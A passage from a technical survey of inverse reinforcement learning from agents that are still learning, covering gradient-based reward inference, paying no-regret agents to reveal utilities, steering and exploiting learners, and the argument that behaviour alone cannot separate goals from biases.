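however many updates the observer sees. The error bound of Ramponi and colleagues accordingly has one part that shrinks with the number of updates and another that shrinks only with more data on each policy. They report that the second part did not seem to matter in their experiments. One of the conference reviewers of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* asked why, in that case, the error in the weights did not fall to zero.

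If the learning rate is unknown, the observer can recover only its product with the reward weights, as with β in the Boltzmann rule. This is harmless when the aim is to find the best policy. But if the learning rate may also change between updates, the observer can learn only from the direction of each step, not its length. In the example with two actions, the direction shows only which action is better. With several features, it can still reveal their relative weights. Ramponi and colleagues require the learning rates to be positive, because a negative rate with all the rewards reversed would fit the same updates. Sceptics have turned this ambiguity into a general argument.

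### How well the gradient method did

Ramponi and colleagues began with a grid world that had five kinds of terrain, with weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the policy parameters and had good estimates of the gradient, it recovered the weights from one update. With only five short trajectories per policy, it needed several updates.

They then let the observer infer the policies and compared their method with that of Jacq and colleagues on four kinds of learner. The gradient method found good weights for all four, including a Q-learner. The older method failed on the gradient learner and needed more updates for two of the others. The gradient method also worked on the simulated robots Hopper and Reacher, although agents learned more slowly from its inferred rewards on Reacher.

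The comparison on Hopper was not quite fair because, as a reviewer noted, the gradient method had informative features, such as the distance the robot had moved, while the older method had to learn a reward function without them. Two reviewers were also puzzled that agents trained on the inferred rewards for Hopper did better than the learner trained on the true ones. An inferred reward function can differ from the true one and be easier to learn from, so high scores do not prove that the observer has found the learner's goal. Jacq and colleagues measured success in the same way in their robot experiments.

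A small driving experiment did compare the weights themselves. A simulated car learned to enter a busy road, and the observer saw ten updates.

| Feature | True weight | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Each step of delay | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerky movement | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Crash or safety violation | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

Ramponi and colleagues describe the inferred weights as quite similar to the real ones, and the observer correctly identified crashes as by far the most important feature. But it underestimated how much a crash matters relative to delay. A crash counts as much as about 590 steps of delay under the true weights, but only about 24 under the inferred ones. A car using the inferred rewards would therefore accept about 25 times as much risk of a crash to save the same amount of time.

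### Policies that change after every episode

Both methods need a batch of actions from each policy, but many learners update after every episode or even every action. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore group consecutive episodes into bundles and fit one policy to each bundle, as if the learner had not changed within it. They call this bundle behaviour cloning. They then use the changes between fitted policies to train a neural network that represents the rewards, so the observer does not have to choose features in advance.

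Larger bundles contain more data but mix policies that differ more. Let B be the number of episodes in a bundle, T the number of actions per episode, and ε the most that any choice probability can change from one episode to the next. With high probability, the average squared error of the fitted policy, as an estimate of the first policy in the bundle, is at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

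where |Π| is the number of policies the observer considers and δ sets the probability of failure. The middle term falls as the bundle grows, and the other two rise.

In Sivakumar and colleagues' experiment, a learner crossed a grid of 49 squares to reach a goal worth 20, losing between 2 and 5 on the other squares. The learner ran 5,000 episodes of 15 steps, which the researchers divided into 333 bundles of 15 episodes. A policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 57.8 on average, about the same as the learner's own 57.5. The observer could make out the rough shape of the reward function from only the first 50 bundles. The estimates varied most for squares the learner rarely visited.

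The theorem does not explain this success. The experiment used γ = 0.999, so the first term of the bound is about 56,000ε. The squared error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.00002. A learner that slow could change its choice probabilities by at most 9 percentage points over all 5,000 episodes. The bound is probably far too pessimistic here, because it allows for effects that build up over about 1,000 steps, while the episodes lasted only 15.

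The method also assumes that the observer knows the learning rate. It compares the weights of fitted neural networks, but two networks with different weights can behave identically, so the difference between two fitted networks need not match the learner's real update. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce this problem by starting each fit from the previous one and using only the last layer of weights. The structure of the fitted network still matters, though. The learner's network had 16 hidden units, and fitted networks with 8 or 24 worked equally well, but with 32 the score dropped to 46.9.

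### Estimating the whole loss function in real time

Another line of work assumes that the observer sees the learner's parameters directly and wants to keep its estimate current while the learner is running. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the observer divides each change in the parameters by a step size to get a noisy estimate of the gradient, or slope, of the learner's loss, which is the quantity the learner is trying to reduce. The observer gets these estimates only at points the learner visits.

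To find the loss at every parameter value, the observer simulates a point that moves down the estimated slope of the loss, with random noise added to its motion. In the long run, the time the point spends near any parameter value x is proportional to exp(−βL(x)), where L is the loss and β is a constant the observer chooses. With β = 1, if the point spends about 2.7 times as long near one value as near another, the loss at the first value is lower by 1.

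The simulation requires slopes at places where the learner has never been. Earlier versions, such as *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023), estimate them from observed updates, giving more weight to those nearby. This is slow where the learner seldom goes. *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy and Snow, 2026) expresses the missing slope as a ratio of two ordinary averages over all the observed paths. With N paths, the error shrinks as 1/√N, even though no path passes exactly through the point where the slope is needed.

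The method requires a very cooperative learner, one that adds random noise to its updates and restarts from random positions. The observer must also see how the slope itself changes along each path. The method recovers a loss for each setting of the parameters, not a reward for each state and action. For a seller whose only parameter is a price, this loss is the negative of the profit at each price. For a robot controlled by a neural network, the loss shows which networks the robot's training favours, but not which events it rewards.

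### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, each one's best action depends on what the others do, and all of them are changing. *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the method of Jacq and colleagues to this case. Each agent evaluates its options while the others keep their policies fixed, and then all of them make a soft improvement at once, which may leave an agent worse off. The inference still works because it depends on how the agents update, not on whether they gain. It recovers each agent's reward up to shaping, averaged over the others' actions.

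In the experiment, two agents on a grid of nine squares tried to reach a corner while staying close to each other or keeping apart. After ten rounds of updates, the correlation between inferred and true rewards averaged 0.54 when both agents had the same kind of goal and 0.44 when their goals differed. Caliskan and colleagues also compared each inferred reward function with the true one it was not meant to match. These correlations were 0.40 and 0.32, compared with 0.55 and 0.47 for the correct matches. Much of the agreement therefore comes from features that all the reward functions shared, such as a reward for reaching the corner.

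Their more useful contribution for an observer is a way to check an answer. The observer uses the inferred rewards to predict the learner's next policy. If the logarithms of the predicted probabilities are all within δ of the true ones, the inferred rewards are within

δα(1 + γ)

of a shaped version of the true rewards. With α = 0.3, γ = 0.96 and δ = 0.1, the error is below 0.06. The guarantee applies only if the learner really makes soft improvements.

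### When the learner follows another rule

Assuming the wrong learning rule can bias the inferred rewards even when the observer knows every policy exactly. In the earlier example with two actions, rewards of 1 and 0, and α = 0.5, a full soft improvement takes the log-odds of the better action, ln(p/(1 − p)), straight to 2. If a cautious learner covers only half the remaining distance each time, the log-odds go from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. An observer who assumes full improvements infers a reward gap of 0.5 from the first update and 0.75 from the second, when the true gap is 1.

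The disagreement indicates that the assumed rule is wrong, which the observer could not have detected from a single update, and it provides enough information to correct the mistake. The second change in log-odds is half the first, so if the pattern continues, the log-odds will approach 2, which gives the correct gap of 1. Three policies are enough to infer both the learner's caution and its rewards, provided that α is known and the observer has considered that the learner might be cautious.

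The experiments with mismatched learners are encouraging but narrow. Q-learning, PPO and soft improvements all tend to shift probability towards actions that have earned high reward, and both methods rely on this tendency. None of the experiments used data from people, and one reviewer criticised the gradient method for this. People may learn in ways that no standard algorithm describes. Studies with human-like demonstrators have examined what happens when the observer's model of the demonstrator is wrong.

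### Inferring the rule when the reward is known

Neuroscientists have the opposite problem, because they control the reward and want to know how the animal learns. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* follows 31 mice as they go from guessing to reliable performance on a perceptual decision task. Its model treats each choice as depending on hidden weights, which change after every trial according to a candidate learning rule plus noise, and the researchers compare how well different rules predict the choices. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a rule that directly adjusts the policy fitted nine mice significantly better than a rule with the same number of free parameters that first learns the value of each option. If this holds more widely, gradient methods may describe animals better than methods based on action values. But even researchers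 who control the reward may have to test what the animal treats as one. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, researchers rewarded mice by stimulating their dopamine neurons and fitted two versions of Q-learning. In one, a cue counted as a reward in itself. In the other, the stimulation acted as a prediction error, the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected.

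## Changing the incentives and watching how the agents respond

Some observers can control part of the learner's reward, as the researchers who stimulated the mice's dopamine neurons did, so they don't have to wait for the learner to make an informative choice. If a subscriber watches only thrillers, a passive observer can tell that they prefer thrillers to comedies, but not by how much. The service can measure how strong that preference is by offering a credit for watching a comedy.

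If a thriller is again worth 1 to the subscriber and a comedy 0.8, they stay with thrillers when the credit is below 0.2 and switch to comedies when it is higher. The service can try a credit of 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, halving the range each time. After ten trials, it knows the switching point to within 0.001. The switching point is in the same units as the credit, so the service can set the scale of the rewards without knowing β.

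This search works if the subscriber responds at once, but a learner may respond to its whole history. Suppose the subscriber knows what each genre would have given them every evening and picks the one with the higher running total. After 100 evenings without credits, thrillers lead by 20. If the service then offers 0.3 for each comedy, comedies become better by 0.1 an evening and take 200 evenings to catch up. A service that watched for only 100 of those evenings would wrongly conclude that the gap was more than 0.3. Low regret does not rule out this delay. Over all 300 evenings, each genre would have given the subscriber 300 in total, so a subscriber who watched only thrillers has no regret.

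### Payments that cancel out the preferences

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, solve this problem by adjusting the payments continually. Their observer, the principal, knows which actions are available and that the agent's utility for each lies between 0 and 1, but doesn't know the utilities themselves. In every round the observer sets a payment for each action, the agent chooses an action without seeing the current payments, and the observer sees the choice. The agent then receives its utility plus the payment for that action. The agent may use any algorithm that keeps its total regret below C√T throughout the T rounds, for some constant C, and it need not know its utilities in advance.

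For one agent with m actions, the observer proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a payment of 1 for every action.
2. Observe the probability with which the agent chooses each action. If only the action itself is visible, treat its probability as 1.
3. Reduce each action's payment by √(m/T) times its probability. Then move to the nearest set of payments that lie between 0 and 2 and add up to m.
4. After T rounds, average the payments for each action. The lower the average, the more the agent likes the action.

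With two genres and 10,000 rounds, each thriller the subscriber watches shifts about 0.007 of payment from thrillers to comedies. The average payments approach 0.9 for thrillers and 1.1 for comedies. At those payments, both genres give the subscriber 1.9 in total, so the service can infer that the subscriber values thrillers 0.2 more than comedies.

The method works because the observer and the agent play a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to raise its total reward and the observer tries to lower it. Let u_a be the utility of action a minus the average utility of all actions, and let p̄_a be the average payment for action a.

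1. Payments of 1 − u_a would have given the agent exactly 1 per round, whatever it chose. The observer's adjustment rule is itself a no-regret algorithm, so the agent's average reward cannot be much more than 1.
2. The agent also has low regret, so no fixed action would have earned much more than the agent did. This means that u_a + p̄_a is not much more than 1 for any action.
3. Across the actions, these sums average exactly 1. If none of them is far above 1, none can be far below it, so p̄_a is close to 1 − u_a.

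The argument depends only on the agent's regret, so the observer doesn't need to know which algorithm the agent runs. To estimate every utility difference to within about ε, the observer needs a number of rounds proportional to (m³ + C²m²)/ε². Making the estimates ten times as precise therefore takes 100 times as many rounds. A passive observer of the advertiser who pays q² dollars for q clicks needed 10,000 times as many for the same gain in precision.

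This result depends on the payments. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that an observer who can influence an agent only through the observer's own moves in a game cannot, in general, learn the agent's utilities without knowing details of the agent's algorithm.

### Several agents at once

When agents interact, an action's utility depends on what the others do, so Zhang and colleagues study one agent and one combination of the others' actions at a time. The observer sends each of the other agents a signal naming an action and pays that agent 2 for taking it, which outweighs any difference in utility. The observer then sends the agent under study a special signal and runs the single-agent method.

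Signals also divide each agent's history into separate parts, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent has low regret for each signal individually. Without this assumption, an agent that had earlier done much better than any fixed action could behave arbitrarily for a long time before its regret became positive.

The number of rounds is a polynomial in M, the number of combinations of actions, divided by ε². M grows quickly, and ten agents with two actions each already have 1,024 combinations. Leaving out a logarithmic factor in the first term, any method needs at least

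max{ nM log(1/ε), C²/(4ε²) }

rounds for n agents. The first term arises because there are about nM utilities to learn and each round of choices carries little information. The second arises because two agents with slightly different utilities and slightly different regrets can behave identically.

However much the observer pays, it learns only the differences between an agent's own actions. The Stag Hunt, a standard game with two hunters, shows why this matters. Each hunter's payoffs are as follows:

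| Own choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hare | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The observer can learn that hunting stag is better than hunting hare by 0.3 if the other hunter also hunts stag, and worse by 0.6 if the other hunts hare. But the hunters would behave the same way if both payoffs in the first column were 0.5 lower, and they would then be better off hunting hares together (0.6 each) than stags together (0.5 each). An observer who wants to help them therefore cannot tell from their behaviour which outcome to aim for.

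### Steering agents towards an outcome

An observer with an objective of its own does not need the missing information. Differences in utility are enough to predict whether agents will follow a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues use them to steer agents in three steps:

1. Estimate the differences to within ε.
2. Among the plans of recommendations and payments that no agent would gain by disobeying, find the one that is best for the observer after deducting the payments.
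3. Send the recommendations in the remaining rounds, adding slightly more than 2ε to the payments to cover errors in the estimates.

The gap between the observer's average result and the best plan's shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4). Even an observer who knew the utilities from the start could not guarantee a higher average in the long run, because some no-regret agents limit every observer to the best plan's result.

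### Fresh contexts and hidden moves

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, return to the search for a switching point. They give the agent a new context, or signal, for each test and assume that it learns afresh there. To find the credit that makes the subscriber switch to comedies, the observer starts with a range from 0 to 1 and repeats these steps:

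1. Test two credits in separate contexts, one a quarter and the other three quarters of the way through the range.
2. Count a credit as high enough if the subscriber chooses comedies in at least three quarters of the rounds, and as too low if they do so in at most a quarter. Anything in between is inconclusive.
3. Use the conclusive results to shrink the range, leaving a margin for regret.

The two credits cannot both be close to the switching point, so at least one test is conclusive. In the example, the test at 0.25 may be inconclusive because the true gap is 0.2, but the test at 0.75 cuts the range to between 0 and 0.83. With C = 1, each of these tests takes 256 rounds. Later tests take longer because they must detect smaller differences. For a single agent with many actions, the total number of rounds grows linearly with m, whereas the bound for the earlier method grows as m³.

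Yorulmaz and Başar also extend the approach to games with several moves and private information, such as poker. After a hand, the observer knows which moves the players made but not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. The observer can still learn how much better one action is than another at a given decision point, for any fixed plan of everyone's other moves, by paying players according to the final outcome. The bound on the number of rounds is larger for decision points that play seldom reaches. It is 100 times larger for a point that play reaches once in 100 rounds than for one it reaches once in ten. The observer must also run tests for every combination of complete plans, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

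The steering algorithm learns and steers at the same time. It aims for an outcome that the agents would keep to without payment, so the average payment can fall towards zero. But the guaranteed rate is only T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the average payment can take 256 times as many rounds.

Yorulmaz and Başar simulated this algorithm on the Stag Hunt with the payoffs above, using the hunters' average payoff as the observer's objective. They had to give the observer this objective because it could not have learned from the hunters' behaviour that stags were better for both. The hunters soon obeyed the recommendations, which gradually concentrated on hunting stag together. In a second experiment, on a simplified form of poker, average payments and the observer's shortfall also fell after an initial period.

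### A robot that assists a learner

An observer can also intervene without paying, by choosing what the learner experiences. The robot in Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit can do this because it makes the final choice. If it simply follows the human's most frequent proposal, the pair can get stuck on an inferior option. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can prevent this by also trying every option itself from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping. The proof assumes that the human proposes the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The human then learns what every option is worth, and the share of rounds in which the pair chooses an inferior option falls to zero.

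A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, and the human proposes the last option again after a 1 and a different one after a 0. Acting alone, this person would keep choosing inferior options a fixed share of the time. But the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each proposal, so it can follow the best possible strategy as if it had seen the rewards itself.

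More generally, Chan and colleagues show that a robot can do well only if the proposals carry enough information. To pick the best of N options with an error probability of at most f, it needs at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. With 16 options and an error probability of 0.1, this is 2.6 bits.

In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to assist particular kinds of learner and then paired them with other kinds. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

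| Human's actual method | Robot trained for this method | Robot trained for "best so far" | Robot trained for a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a 1, switch after a 0 | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Choose each option with its probability of being best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favour options that are still uncertain | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
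| Nearly optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

Treating the learner as an expert made matters worse in four cases out of five. A robot that modelled learning crudely, as "best so far", helped every learner with room to improve. But a model of learning can be worse than none: a robot trained for the nearly optimal learner left the one in the second row 2.21 worse off. Chan and colleagues did not test the robots with real people, who may learn differently from all of these learners.

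In another version, the robot had to choose in each round between acting itself and letting the human act. The trained robot first tried the options on the human's behalf, then watched what the human chose, and then picked the option it judged best. When Chan and colleagues trained the robot to assist an expert, it skipped the first stage.

### Costs and agents that look ahead

Payments can cost far more than the information is worth. Zhang and colleagues' single-agent method pays about 1 per round, as much as the largest possible difference between two actions. Over 10,000 rounds, the service would spend about 10,000 to measure a difference of 0.2.

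In some games, the observer can save little on payments. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which an agent's preferred action makes everyone else's choices irrelevant. In every round in which the observer wants to learn about the others, it has to pay that agent to do something else.

The agent must also not look ahead. Suppose the subscriber realises that the service will later pay whatever it takes to get them to watch comedies. During a 100-evening test with a credit of 0.35, they refuse every comedy, giving up 0.15 an evening, or 15 in total. If the service concludes that they need a credit of 0.5 and pays it on the next 1,000 evenings, they gain 300 more than they would with a credit of 0.2.

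Low regret over the whole record does not exclude this strategy. The subscriber's total regret is 15, less than the square root of 1,100 (about 33). *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* describes learners of this kind, which set themselves a regret budget and use it to counter the other player's attempts to explore. A longer test makes the pretence harder to sustain, as does assuming low regret within each context, but Yorulmaz and Başar list that assumption as one to relax.

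### When the observer exploits the learner

A predictable response to incentives helps an observer to infer goals, but it also makes the learner open to manipulation. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, consider a leader who knows the learner's payoffs and wants to earn as much as possible from it. Their targets are mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well behind the best. Exponential weights is one example. The following game is based on theirs, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

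| Leader's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A leader that commits to a fixed mixture of Up and Down cannot average more than 0. If it plays Down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the leader loses 2. If it plays Down less often, even Right gives the leader no more than 0 on average.

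The leader does much better by changing course halfway, playing Up for 500 rounds and Down for the next 500. In the first half the learner plays Left, whose total reaches 50. Left loses its lead after 50 rounds of Down, and the learner then moves to Right because Middle is still 450 behind. Middle catches up only in the last round. The leader earns 2 in each of the final 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

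The learner ends with 0, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no regret. But it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle every time it played Right, which is a swap regret of 0.45 per round. Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner with vanishing swap regret, a leader can do no better in the long run than by making the best fixed commitment. The same is true against any no-regret learner with only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret.

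Hartline shows that this protection can take effect very slowly, and notes that games with private information or several moves require conditions stricter than low swap regret. Steering can also harm agents without exploiting any weakness in how they learn. In the Stag Hunt, for example, hunting hares together is also an equilibrium. An observer who preferred it could pay two stag hunters to switch and then reduce the payments to almost nothing, leaving each with a payoff of 0.6 instead of 1. Even with low swap regret, the hunters would not return to stags, because hunting hares is each hunter's best reply to the other.

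## The sceptical view: behaviour cannot separate goals from the way they are pursued

All the methods so far assume some link between what an agent wants and what it does. They take the agent to be nearly optimal, to have low regret, to update by a known rule or to respond to payments. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an observer cannot learn this link from any amount of the agent's behaviour.

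They call the link a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for a pair (p, R) that produces it:

p(R) = π

This is one equation with two unknowns, the planner and the reward function. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because each one satisfies the equation when paired with a planner that returns π whatever the rewards are.

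Suppose a subscriber means to watch one episode and go to bed, but usually watches four. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What the fourth episode was |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues its rewards but gives in to temptation | Sleep is better than a fourth episode | A mistake |
| Indifferent: acts the same whatever the rewards | Zero for everything | Neither good nor bad |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the subscriber does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what they wanted |
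| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the subscriber does, 0 for anything else | The worst choice available |
| The tempted planner, reversed | Sleep is worse than a fourth episode | A lucky slip by someone trying to do badly |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. A second environment helps with the ambiguities that remain when the agent is a perfect expert, but not with these pairs, because the observer can extend each of them to any environment.

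Acting on the wrong pair can lead to a large loss. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the observer adopts, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible. With two films and rewards between −1 and 1, an observer who chooses the wrong film can lose 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no policy guarantees a smaller one.

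An observer who can influence the agent may even gain from the ambiguity. Suppose ordinary viewing is worth 10, and a video service finds an autoplay setting that keeps a subscriber watching all night. The service gives a 5 per cent chance that the subscriber enjoys this, which would be worth 300, and a 95 per cent chance that the setting has overridden their preferences, which would be worth nothing. The expected reward from autoplay is 15, which is more than 10, so the service turns it on.

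### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. With a short addition, a program for any pair that fits is therefore also a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.
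2. A program for the policy needs only a short addition to become a program for a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, the addition gives 1 to whatever the policy does and then picks the highest number.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also takes only a short addition, so the true pair and its reverse are about equally simple.
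5. The true pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how much they cost.

The first four steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fifth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of what is rational differ across cultures and individuals, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for making them.

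The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for bidding software, because a short program can combine exponential weights with a simple reward function and still produce complicated behaviour. But the third step still applies, so the true pair would only tie with the degenerate ones. Counting running time as well as program length does not break the tie, because the degenerate pairs can run about as fast as the policy itself.

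### Climbing and descending

The policy in this argument can depend on everything that has happened so far, so a learner's whole course of learning counts as one policy, and the argument applies to it unchanged.

For a gradient learner, the reversed pair takes a simple form. Let g(R) be the gradient of the expected reward under R. Changing the sign of every reward changes the sign of the gradient, so

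θ + η·g(R) = θ − η·g(−R)

A learner that climbs the gradient of R makes the same update as one that descends the gradient of −R at the same learning rate. Suppose a subscriber has a learning rate of 0.5 and chooses a thriller over a horror film with probability p = 60 per cent, which corresponds to θ = 0.405. The gradient is then p(1 − p) = 0.24 times the difference in reward between the two films.

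| | Climbs the gradient of R | Descends the gradient of −R |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a thriller | 1 | −1 |
| Reward for a horror film | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Change in θ | +0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 | −0.5 × (−0.24) = 0.12 |
| New probability of a thriller | 62.8% | 62.8% |

Every later update will also be the same for both. An observer who assumes a learning rate of +0.5 infers a reward gap of 0.12/(0.5 × 0.24) = 1, while one who assumes −0.5 infers a gap of −1 and recommends horror films. The formula of Jacq and colleagues has the same weakness, since a negative α reverses the sign of every reward it returns.

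Few subscribers try to bore themselves, but one who gives up thrillers after a single bad film misleads the observer in the same way.

### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it far from solved.

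Such a table would remove much of the difficulty specific to learners. The observer could look up what the subscriber would choose after seeing every film in the catalogue, so inexperience would no longer hide their tastes. But experience doesn't correct every mistake. Someone who has stayed up too late a hundred times may do it again.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of such a mistake. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. An observer who assumes that people make only random errors cannot tell which explanation is right.

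The observer also cannot choose between the models by predictive accuracy, because the table already predicts perfectly. To do better than the person, the observer has to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, which requires a model of the person's errors. Christiano doubts that such a model is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he does not expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

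People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and think researchers should look for a minimal set of them.

### Assuming some competence

One such assumption is that the learner does fairly well by its own standards. A limit on regret expresses this, and it deals with most reversed goals. Suppose the best fixed action would have earned M per round, the worst would have earned m, and the learner earned x. Its regret is M − x under R. Under −R the worst action becomes the best, so the regret is x − m. The two regrets add up to

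(M − x) + (x − m) = M − m

If the observer allows a regret of at most ε, R and −R can both fit only if the highest and lowest achievable expected rewards, M and m, differ by at most 2ε, so the rewards must be nearly flat. A learner who picks the better of two actions 90 per cent of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, has a regret of 0.1 under the true rewards and 0.9 under the reversed ones. Any limit between those figures excludes the reversed rewards. It may not exclude the reversed rewards divided by ten, whose regret is 0.09, and no limit excludes rewards that are all zero.

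The greedy pair also remains possible, because a learner that gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does has no regret. To exclude it, the observer must restrict the rewards as well. For example, if each genre has a fixed reward, a thriller cannot be worth 1 on nights when the subscriber picks it and 0 on other nights.

Methods that involve money also assume, often without saying so, that agents would rather receive money than pay it. Nekipelov and colleagues subtract payments from a bidder's profit, so their set excludes a reversed bidder, who enjoys paying. Zhang and colleagues similarly assume that agents like to receive payments. These assumptions are safe for most advertisers, but they come from general knowledge of people and firms. The sceptics' theorem still holds, because the observer avoids its conclusion only by adding information that is not in the record.

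### Learning the biases from known rewards

Shah and colleagues tried to assume less and learn the planner from data. Their simulated demonstrators moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Some demonstrators planned optimally, some were short-sighted or gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Each also had a noisy version, which made 12 in all. The observer used a neural network as its model of the planner and learned it in one of two ways:

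1. It trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.
2. It trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

The researchers measured what fraction of the maximum reward an agent would earn by optimising the inferred rewards. They also tested how well the observer predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls in the grid moved.

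| Observer's approach | Reward earned, average of all demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

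Without the near-optimal start, the observer predicted actions best but learned almost nothing about the goal. This strongly supports Christiano's claim that accurate prediction is not enough.

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network was an imperfect planner. With an exact planning algorithm, the observer earned 98.1 per cent for the optimal demonstrator, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. The averages across all 12 demonstrators are more favourable to learning, because the exact algorithm failed badly with some of the noisy ones and earned only 71.9 per cent overall.

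The sceptical objection fails for tasks whose rewards are known. An indifferent planner would ignore changes in the rewards, and a reversed one would respond in the wrong direction, so neither would fit the demonstrator's behaviour. But someone must know those rewards from another source, and the demonstrator must plan the same way in tasks where the rewards are unknown. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption very strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, a person who learns sensibly in a paid laboratory game may not learn that way when choosing films.

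*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the link between rewards and behaviour from cases with known rewards. It accepts the impossibility result and concludes that methods limited to behaviour must make strong assumptions about that link. A similar trade-off arises for agents who must spend effort or attention to gather information. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, an analyst who knows such an agent's utility can reconstruct how heavily the agent weighs that effort or attention, but if the analyst knows neither the utility nor the weight, arbitrary choices of the two can fit the data.

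### Looking inside the agent

Another response is to use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. Two goals that are exact opposites in this hand could each explain her call. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose.

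An observer who could see her decision process could tell the two versions of her apart. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But to interpret the process, the observer must know which part of it represents the cards and which represents the chance of winning.

The same difficulty can arise with software. A program that subtracts a gradient at every step is minimising something, but the observer still has to find out whether that quantity is a loss or a reward. For bidding software, the observer can usually look this up in the documentation. Human brains have no documentation, so the observer has to interpret what the quantity represents and faces the sceptics' problem again.

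### When the assumption is almost right

Any assumption about people will be somewhat wrong, so an observer needs to know how much a small error in the assumption matters.

For some purposes, using the wrong model of how the agent chooses actions matters little. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the Boltzmann model still leads to the right optimal policy if, in each state, the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if the probabilities don't otherwise follow the Boltzmann formula. By contrast, a model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

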